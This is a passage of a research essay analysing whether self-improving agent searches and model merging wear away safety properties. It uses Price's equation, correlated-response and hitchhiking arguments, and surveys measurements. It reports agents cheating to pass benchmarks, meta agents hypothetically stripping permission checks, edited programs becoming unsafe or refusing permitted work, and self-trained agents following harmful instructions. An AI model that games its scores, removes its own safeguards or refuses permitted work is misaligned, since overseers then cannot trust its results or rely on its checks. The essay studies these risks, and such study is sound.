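Suppose A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 24 and 21. B passes only 21, but its children pass 33 and 36.

| Agent | Own score | Clade score |
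|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75/180 = 42% |
| B | 35% | 90/180 = 50% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A almost three times as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to pick B. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random and modifies the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw only because its rate is uncertain. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

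This only partly protects weak agents. B ranks well because its children perform well. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score. If that score is poor, the agent has its best chance of being selected while the search has run few tests on it.

Wang and colleagues tested the claim by measuring how strongly each method's metric for choosing parents correlated with the best score later found among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

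| Guide | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in the Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

In this comparison, the clade score excludes the tests most closely tied to the answer, including those of the branch that contained the best descendant. The table gives more weight to agents with more tests. If all agents count equally, the clade score's lead shrinks a lot on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41) and grows on Polyglot.

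Part of the mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' best score comes from the measure itself. The starting agent is usually one of the weakest, but every other agent descends from it, so its descendants' best score is the best score any modification reached. The same holds, less extremely, for other early agents, which have many descendants and so more chances at a high maximum. This would lower the correlation even if good agents reliably had good children. In Rong He's analysis, which compares parents with their immediate children, most of a difference in measured score passes to the next generation. An agent's score is therefore a fair guide to its next child's score, but a poorer guide to the best score its descendants may eventually reach.

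The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40% to 56.7% with a budget of 800 task evaluations. With the same budget and starting score, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors, reached 50.0%. Each gap between these final scores is two tasks. The difference in computing time was much clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

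The clade score may not explain all of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's improvement over the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the two differ in how they allocate tests as well as in how they choose parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides, one test at a time, whether to test an existing agent or create a new one. Its rule allows about 55 agents for 800 evaluations, or roughly 15 tests per agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs up to 60 tests on each new agent as soon as it is created, so the same budget can produce far fewer agents.

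In a longer search over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent that reached 61.4% also scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, while its ancestor scored 34.8%, so most of the improvement evidently carried over to new tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with perfect knowledge of clade potential could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every modification takes the same amount. The first assumption matters most for safety, because it means that nothing an agent does between the first modification and the last, including any harm it causes, affects whether the search counts as successful.

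The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that an agent able to rewrite itself may change in unexpected ways, and says that everything ran in a sandbox. The experiments measure coding accuracy, correlations and computing time, but no safety property. Judging agents by their descendants would also complicate safety checks on parents, because a parent could pass a refusal test while the children that earned it a high clade score fail.

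### When the editor is part of what evolves

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark may also get better at improving itself. This would not hold for a poetry benchmark, because writing better poems doesn't help an agent rewrite its code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into one editable program to get around this. The task agent does the work that earns the score. The meta agent reads the results of earlier agents and rewrites the program, including its own part. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses a fixed procedure, written by its designers, to choose what kind of improvement to ask for.

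The table shows median scores from five runs of each method, on tasks kept out of the search. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes a scoring function used to train a simulated robot.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
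| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the early progress was learning to use that format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, but their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant. On Polyglot, they did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

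The no-archive version again removes selection along with the archive, because every new agent becomes the next parent however badly it performs. The comparison therefore can't separate their effects.

A better final score could still come from a better task agent rather than a better editor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by giving an earlier and a later editor the same starting point and seeing which gets further. The result isn't always clear. In one such comparison, the final scores were 0.780 for an editor discovered by search and 0.782 for one designed by people.

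Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They held each meta agent fixed and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The starting meta agent achieved a median improvement of zero, while meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics achieved substantial improvements. A further ablation showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. The evolved meta agents had developed methods such as keeping a persistent memory and tracking the performance of earlier versions.

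If good editing habits carry over to a new domain, bad ones may too. A flaw in a task agent affects that agent's work and whatever its descendants inherit, but a flaw in a meta agent can shape every edit in its lineage. If a meta agent started removing permission checks because they slow the agent down, restoring the checks in one child wouldn't help for long, because the same meta agent would probably remove them from the next.

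In the main experiments, the agents couldn't edit the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary work on letting agents change that rule. The researchers used sandboxing and human oversight throughout. Their benchmarks cover coding, paper review, reward design and mathematics grading. None of the benchmarks measures refusal, honest reporting or staying within authorised scope.

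### Searching over merged weights

All of these searches change only the scaffold, so they leave the model's refusal training intact. AC/DC instead searches over merged model weights, so the effects of refusal training can be lost.

The parents of a merged model may have had different safety training. Two models could rely on different parts of their weights to refuse the same requests, so averaging those weights does not guarantee that the child will refuse them too. A reviewer also cannot read a merge the way they can read an edit made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a merge consists of small changes to billions of numbers. Someone has to test the merged model to find out whether it still refuses what its parents refused.

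## When selecting on one trait changes another

The designers of these searches published almost no safety measurements, so the case that selecting for capability erodes safety rests largely on a general argument. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation systematically rewards capability over safety unless the fitness score includes safety, and they call this an intrinsic property of optimisation. As evidence, they cite a finding that safety training makes models worse at reasoning, which suggests that variants that have lost some of that training might score higher.

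But safety properties don't always lower a model's score. If a permission check takes a millisecond and never changes a test result, variants without it score no better, so selection on the score doesn't favour removing it. The argument therefore needs further premises.

### The premises

1. Variants differ in how safe they are.
2. Children inherit at least part of what makes their parents more or less safe.
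3. Either higher-scoring variants tend to be less safe, or modification lowers safety on average.
4. Nothing removes the less safe variants.

The two halves of premise 3 describe separate causes, and either would be enough. They don't need the same support from the other premises.

| Condition | If selection causes the loss | If modification causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variants already differ in safety | needed | not needed |
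| Children inherit the difference or the damage | needed for losses to build up | needed for losses to build up |
| Higher scorers are less safe | needed | not needed |
| Modification lowers safety on average | not needed | needed |
| Nothing removes the less safe variants | needed | needed |

If every variant refuses 92% of harmful requests, selecting among them can't change the average refusal rate. Searches that edit only the scaffold may come close to this, because all their variants use the same trained weights. Modification can lower the average even when the variants don't differ in how often they refuse. If every child refuses one percentage point less often than its parent, the average falls even when the search picks parents at random.

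Whether a loss of safety lasts depends on inheritance. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) distinguishes the immediate effects of selection, which biologists can measure without knowing anything about heredity, from the evolutionary response in the next generation, which depends on genetic variation. A team that tests 100 model variants and deploys the top scorer gets the immediate effect whether or not anything is inherited. For selection to keep lowering safety over 50 generations, child models have to resemble their parents.

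*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* reports that in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run, a parent that scored 10 points above another on coding tended to have children that scored 6.5 points higher. The logs provide no such figure for how closely children resemble their parents in safety.

Premise 4 can fail by accident. An agent that deletes files outside its task may delete one that the tests need and score lower on a coding benchmark. Becoming more willing to write malware does not lower an agent's score in this way.

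### Splitting the change in two

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that happens between parents and children. He wrote it for the frequency of a gene, but it works for any trait that we can express as a number:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, such as its refusal rate, and w is its number of children. Δz is its children's average value minus its own, w̄ is the mean number of children per parent, and E is the average over all parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is negative if parents with more children tend to refuse less.

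The change in average safety is the sum of two parts. The first comes from some parents having more children than others. The second is the average change in safety from parent to child, counting each parent once per child.

Price's equation also applies to things that don't reproduce. He gives the example of students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. If their IQs don't change during the course, the covariance term gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. The other term accounts for any change in their IQs.

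Now take four models whose children replace them. Each modification lowers the refusal rate by 0.01.

| Parent's refusal rate | Children | Refusal rate of each child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | none |
| 0.96 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.84 | 2 | 0.83 |

The parents' mean refusal rate is 0.920, and they have one child each on average, so w̄ = 1.

- The average of w times z is (0 + 0.96 + 0.90 + 1.68)/4 = 0.885. Subtracting 0.920 gives a selection term of −0.035.
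- The modification term is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 × (−0.01) = −0.010.

The mean therefore falls by 0.045, to 0.875, which is also the plain average of the four children's values. Selection caused more than three quarters of the fall.

If the safest parent had two children and the least safe had none, the selection term would be +0.035. The mean would rise to 0.945, even though every modification reduced safety.

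Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of every search. We can use it to calculate how much of a measured fall in safety came from selection, but not to predict whether safety will fall in the next search.

Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.003 and the slope is about −11.7, or 0.12 fewer children for each extra percentage point of refusal. If the slope were the same but refusal rates were half as spread out, the variance would be a quarter as large, and selection would lower the mean by 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.5.

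### When the terms mislead

Whether a loss appears in the selection term or the modification term depends on which children we count. Suppose a parent refuses 90% of harmful requests and has two children that refuse 92% and 84%. On average, modification lowered the refusal rate by two points. If the search discards the first child because it can no longer edit code, and we count only the survivor, modification appears to have lowered the rate by six points. The extra four points came from discarding a child. Price warned about the same mistake in biology, where a count that omits some of the offspring conceived mixes in selection that happened after conception. Many searches discard broken children, so anyone measuring how modification affects safety has to test those children too, if they still run.

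Noise causes a different problem by making modification look safer than it is. Suppose the four refusal rates above are partly luck, so that children keep only 65% of their parent's distance from the average, and modification still lowers the refusal rate by 0.01. The mean then falls to 0.887. The selection term is still −0.035, so the modification term has to be +0.002, as if modification had made the models slightly safer. The parent that tested worst was partly unlucky, so its two children tested better without being any safer.

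*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the equation that handles this better. It puts the children's trait into the covariance and averages the change from parent to child with equal weight on every parent. The selection term is then −0.023 and the modification term is −0.010, which is the true loss from modification. But this version needs children from every parent, so someone has to modify the parents that the search passed over.

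### Picking the top scorer of 100

Suppose 100 variants have scores and safety that are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear. The correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two go together. If a variant scores x standard deviations above average, its expected safety is ρx standard deviations above average. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer's expected safety differs from the average by about 2.5ρ standard deviations.

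| Variants tested | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 | 0 | +0.31 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1,000 | −0.65 | 0 | +0.65 |

If refusal rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, a shift of −0.50 standard deviations means the winner's refusal rate is two points lower than the average variant's. Testing ten times as many variants makes the shift only modestly larger.

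Selecting for capability therefore lowers safety if higher-scoring models tend to be less safe, raises it if they tend to be safer, and on average leaves it unchanged if the two traits are unrelated. Lin and colleagues' "intrinsic property" would require ρ, the correlation between capability and safety, to be negative everywhere, and only measurements on real models can show whether it is.

The shift is also an average over many searches. At ρ = −0.2, the top scorer among 100 variants is still safer than average about 30% of the time. Real refusal rates often bunch just below 100%, which a bell curve doesn't describe well.

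Biologists call a change in one trait caused by selection on another a correlated response. They often calculate it with an equation published by Russell Lande in 1979, which Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) write as Δz = Gβ. For two traits, the line for refusal is

change in refusal = (inherited variance of refusal) × β_refusal + (inherited covariance of refusal and coding) × β_coding

Each β measures how strongly fitness depends on its trait when the other trait stays the same. If fitness doesn't depend directly on refusal, β_refusal is zero and only the second product remains.

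As Stinchcombe and colleagues explain, this equation can separate direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through a correlated one, but only among measured traits. The covariance in Price's equation can't separate them at all. Whether selection is direct or indirect affects what a team can do about the loss of a safety property. If refusal falls because the benchmark contains security bugs that cautious agents decline to fix, restoring refusal will lower scores. But if it falls because persistent agents score higher and also happen to refuse less, the team may be able to restore refusal without lowering scores or losing the persistence.

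In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated this kind of selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an effect on a test score and a true value that the test doesn't measure. The test is meant to measure alignment rather than capability, but the same logic applies because selection changes the true value only through its correlation with the score. In the simplest version, the average true value ended at 0.398 when the correlation was 1 and at −0.028 when it was 0. Making selection stronger had much less effect, and the final averages stayed between 0.174 and 0.227. The models in this version never mutated, so selection could only change how common the original beliefs were.

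### Drift

A trait can drift, meaning change by chance, even if selection doesn't act on it and modification has no average effect on it.

If the same numbers of children (0, 1, 1 and 2) were assigned to the four parents by lottery, there would be 12 equally likely arrangements. The selection term averages zero across them, but it is −0.035 in one and +0.035 in another. A single generation in which the less safe models had more children is therefore weak evidence that selection favours them. Such sampling effects average out over many searches, as Price expected, but a team usually runs one search and deploys one variant.

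Modifications can also change a trait by chance. If each one randomly moves refusal up or down by about a point, a lineage of 25 modifications will typically end about five points from where it began, because random steps accumulate with the square root of their number. Coding scores may have drifted in a similar way in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run without an archive, where every working child replaced its parent. Across 25 edits, the average change was +0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* notes that test noise alone could account for that spread, so the run doesn't show how far the agents actually drifted.

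If a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, its refusal rate can rise by at most one percentage point but can fall by 99. Random changes to the model are therefore likely to lower the rate on average, even if none of them targets safety.

### Hitchhiking

Suppose ten variants have equal scores, and one of them has lost the code that asks permission before deleting files. The loss doesn't affect its score. One of the ten then gets a much better editing tool, and its descendants take over the search. If the tool appeared in the variant without the permission check, all later variants will lack the check too, unless an edit restores it. The fault would spread only because it was in the same program as the tool.

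Biologists call this hitchhiking. *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974) analysed how the spread of a useful gene changes the frequencies of nearby genes on the chromosome. *Genetic hitchhiking* (Barton, 2000) notes that selection on some genes inevitably perturbs others, even those with no direct effect on fitness. Sexual reproduction shuffles chromosomes, so genes that are far apart can separate. Without this shuffling, a coding agent that copies and edits its parent's whole program inherits the parent's faults along with its improvements. If a variant has gained a useful tool but lost a safety check, developers could separate the two changes by copying the tool into a variant that still has the check.

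Hitchhiking can remove the check from every variant, but it doesn't change the average share of variants that have it. In the example, 90% of variants start with the check, so the tool has a 90% chance of appearing in one of them. If it does, the check spreads to every variant, and otherwise the check disappears. Averaged over many such searches, the share with the check is still 90%. The effect resembles drift with very large steps. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that for neutral genes, hitchhiking matters more than ordinary random fixation in populations of a million or more, and perhaps of ten thousand or more. The archives of coding agents described earlier are far smaller, so that comparison may not apply to them.

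Average safety falls if edits that improve capability also tend to reduce safety. For instance, removing a confirmation step may make an agent both faster and less careful. Variants with that edit then score higher and are less safe, which is the negative correlation in the best-of-100 calculation.

Eicher suggests that something like hitchhiking occurred in the simulations that included mutation, with beliefs that did badly on the test being carried along by those that did well. In these runs, the average true value fell from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection. The fall is small, and the experiments don't separate hitchhiking from the other effects of mutation.

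### Does 1% per generation become 40%?

Lin and colleagues warn that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation, too small for routine monitoring to catch, adds up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right if each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's compliance:

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

The total loss after 50 generations is 39.5% if each generation loses 1% of the previous generation's level, and 50% if each loses 1% of the original level.

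But they give no measurement to support the 1%, and the result depends heavily on the rate staying constant. These three hypothetical lineages all lose 1% in the first generation.

| Loss in later generations | Total loss after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by a tenth each generation | 9.5% |
| Stays at 1% | 39.5% |
| Grows by a twentieth each generation | 88% |

Losses might level off if the first few modifications damage the most fragile parts of the training and leave the sturdier parts alone. They might also speed up. Lin and colleagues say in the same passage that degradation is not linear and can turn into sudden collapse past a threshold, which also doesn't fit a constant 1%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the average effect of an edit on coding performance fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Safety losses may not follow the same pattern, but there is no obvious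 reason to expect them to be steadier.

Fifty generations is also a long lineage. A search that makes 80 modifications produces a lineage of 80 generations only if it always modifies the newest variant. If every variant has two children, 80 modifications produce a lineage of at most six generations, and a 1% loss in each generation compounds to 5.9%.

Lin and colleagues' argument about monitoring is better supported. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its child refuses 89.1%. With 1,000 test requests for each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the test will usually miss the drop. After ten generations of the same proportional loss, the refusal rate is 81.4%, and the same test will easily detect the difference from the founder. Testing each variant against the founder of its lineage, as well as its parent, would catch a slow loss that no single parent-child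 comparison could show.

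## Whether higher-scoring models are also safer

Selecting for capability can raise or lower safety, depending on whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. Most published estimates of this correlation are based on finished models from different developers. These estimates differ in sign, partly because safety benchmarks test very different things.

### Comparing released models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, the practice the title names.

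They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is its value on that sum:

capability score = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Bᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, and the weights w are the same for every model. The resulting capability score captured 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated a rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite.

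| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

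Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely track capability. But the two strong positive results in the table come from tests of what a model knows. The tests of how a model behaves, which are closer to safety properties as defined here, all have negative correlations. (Three tests of social bias, which is also a kind of behaviour, ranged from −0.37 to +0.33.)

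The jailbreak results are weak evidence of a trade-off. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.3 can easily arise by chance. The results from the three methods also aren't independent, because *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data and finds that the jailbreak benchmarks clearly correlate with one another. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss.

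The results are less negative for newer models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Among 21 models released in 2024–25, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With more models added, the first correlation shrank to −0.16 (40 models) and the second rose to +0.34 (41 models), but both changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, also found only a weak relationship with general capability.

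Small samples can suggest a trade-off that isn't there. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

A model's developer was more informative about its safety than its capability was. Within single developers, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Among models of similar capability, safety still differed substantially between developers. Safety can also differ a lot between models from the same developer. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are the same size and score 47% and 50% on GPQA, but their safety scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, are 0.78 and 0.39. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt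 at a harmful task as safe, so the later model may score lower partly because it is better at finishing tasks.

### The safety tax

A more direct test for a trade-off is to give a model safety training and measure how its reasoning changes. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Tax* with models trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with answers. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every answer has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while the answers in SafeChain have long reasoning. They then tested the models on three reasoning benchmarks and on 1,000 new prompts.

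| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, the starting model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The tax is the drop in reasoning accuracy caused by safety training, here 7.1 points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it the same way and sets it to zero if accuracy does not fall.

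Training on DirectRefusal removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. I suspect part of this loss came from learning to think briefly rather than from learning to refuse, since all the DirectRefusal examples show the same short reasoning.

SafeChain had different effects on two other reasoning models built from the same starting model, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. It lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA accuracy by 1.0 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8.1 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's designers had reported that it improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they tested.

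Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the output of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on another dataset, while maintaining safety. Models lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from their own output. Much of the tax therefore seems to come from the choice of training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods for reducing the tax still leave a slight loss.

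Lin and colleagues cite the tax as their evidence that selection favours less safe variants. The tax shows that adding safety can reduce capability, but it doesn't follow that variants that lose safety will gain capability, as their claim requires. If training on refusals overwrites something a model needs for mathematics, a later modification that damages refusal won't necessarily restore the model's mathematical ability.

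The reasoning models before safety training are more relevant. All three have the same parent, and those with higher GPQA scores gave more harmful answers:

| Model | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 60.4% |

If harm rises with score, as it does across these three models, selecting for capability would lower safety. But three models would fall in this order one time in six even if score and harm were unrelated.

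### When the score rewards unsafe conduct

These comparisons measure safety separately from the benchmark score, but unsafe conduct such as cheating sometimes raises the benchmark score itself. METR, which evaluates AI agents, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

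Consider what this would do in a search. Two hypothetical variants attempt 100 tasks each:

| Variant | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Score if cheating fails | Score if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

A search that counts cheating as success favors B as a parent, even though B is worse at the tasks. If B's children inherit its tendency to cheat, those that cheat more will tend to score higher. Selection then acts directly against honesty, so the β for honesty in the two-trait equation is negative. METR's figures cover a single model, so they show how much cheating can inflate a score, but not how much variants in a search would differ in cheating.

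Benchmarks can also penalise honest work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the longer Huxley-Gödel search. It covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. On these problems, an agent can fix the bug as described and still fail. It might pass by guessing what the tests expect, by remembering the published fix or by getting access to the tests. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Only getting access to the tests is clearly unsafe. If agents can't do that, the flawed tests will mostly add noise to the scores and favour models that remember the fixes.

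A score can also favour a shortcut that becomes unsafe only later, such as the stored permission check in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. How often programs became unsafe depended on which language model edited them. After the permission rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

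### Variants from the same search

A correlation across released models, even a precisely measured one, might have the opposite sign within a search. Suppose one developer's model scores 30% on coding and refuses 70% of harmful requests, while another's scores 60% and refuses 95%. Coding scores and refusal rates are positively correlated across these two models. But if someone starts a search from each model, and each point gained on coding lowers the refusal rate by a point, selecting for coding will lower refusal in both searches.

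Higher-scoring released models could easily be safer as well, because developers who can afford to train very capable models can also afford more safety training. They also tend to do safety training after the model has learned to reason, so it can undo some of the harm that learning to reason did to safety. In the safety-tax experiment, harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% before safety training reduced them again. A search that selects only for capability doesn't include safety training, so its variants may be more like the experiment's model before safety training than like released models.

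Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, provide data closer to what a search would produce. They fine-tuned four small models on each of four tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they used four training settings and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which gives 20 variants of the same parent model.

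Accuracy generally rose throughout training, while harmful answers became more common during the first two passes and less common after that. After the second pass, the more accurate copies of a model therefore tended to be safer than the less accurate ones, whether or not they were safer than the parent. The average effect of modification on safety can have the opposite sign from the correlation between accuracy and safety among the modified copies.

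When Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the most accurate copy for each model and task, it gave harmful answers more often than its parent in 11 of 16 cases and less often in five. The two largest increases are doubtful because both came from models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Such models often answer even safety prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. The results also depended on the safety test. One model fine-tuned on school mathematics was safer than its parent on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

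They also tried SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety. The most accurate of the 20 copies was also the least harmful in one of 16 cases. If accuracy and harm were unrelated, this would happen 5% of the time, or about 0.8 times in 16, so the result does not by itself indicate a trade-off. The top scorer will usually not be the safest variant even when selection has no effect on average safety.

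However, this was a single round of fine-tuning, without repeated selection. Some searches measure both traits over many rounds, but they also select on both. *Harmony Harness* (2026) runs generated code to check whether it works and whether known exploits against it fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentBreeder, a quality-diversity search that selects for capability and safety together. Selecting on both can distort the correlation between them. If a search keeps variants that are either very capable or very safe and discards the rest, the survivors will show a negative correlation even if the two traits are unrelated.

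*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that modify their own instructions, memory or tools with paired agents that don't. The self-modifying agents usually complete more tasks but have safety failures that their counterparts lack. The benchmark is designed to find such cases. It starts with safety tests that the unmodified agent passes and revises them to find failures by the modified one. It can show that useful changes sometimes cause harm later, but not how often, or whether more capable variants are generally less safe.

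To measure the correlation within a search, researchers would need capability and safety scores for every working variant, including discarded ones, from a search that selects only on capability. Repeating both kinds of test would reduce the noise that pulls a measured correlation towards zero. Recording how many children each variant had would also let researchers calculate the covariance term in Price's equation.

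Researchers would need about 190 independent variants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 between capability and safety scores. A run of 80 modifications could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or stronger, and the correlation would have to be stronger still if many variants were broken or closely related. Researchers could combine several runs if they first calculated the correlation within each run, so that differences between starting models didn't distort the result. If the variants from earlier searches are still stored, researchers could run the safety tests on them without repeating the searches. No one appears to have published such measurements for a search that selects only on capability.

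## What modification does to safety before any selection

Most published experiments on self-improving models measure how much modification alone damages safety. Researchers repeatedly update one model or agent, with no competing variants and no archive of earlier versions to return to, and compare its safety before and after. Each parent has exactly one child, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero and the modification term accounts for the whole change in safety.

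Many of these updates use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. This selects among one model's answers rather than among models. It happens within the step that turns a parent into a child, so it counts here as modification.

### Training on problems the model sets itself

In Absolute Zero, a method for training without human data, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that all four models they tested, of 7 or 14 billion parameters, gave safe responses to harmful requests less often after this training. The researchers also ran the training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing safety every 10 steps, and found that safety trended downwards over the run.

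One of the 7-billion-parameter models ended with a safe rate of 59.5%. A short round of safety training then raised this to 62.75%, still below where the model had started. The gain could be due to chance if the test had only a few hundred prompts.

Two of the four were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in refusing requests, so their losses may differ from those of a finished chat model. Shao and colleagues also tested two models with more refusal training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less safe after learning from planning tasks in environments that it had generated. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links before it trained on tasks built around its own failures, but afterward it followed the instructions and clicked the links.

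Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measure refusal more cleanly in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They started from three small chat models that refused almost every harmful request, and trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, which improves mathematical reasoning. These runs had no safeguard because they were the baselines for a method of protecting refusal during training.

EVOL-RL has the model write several answers to each problem and scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

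advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

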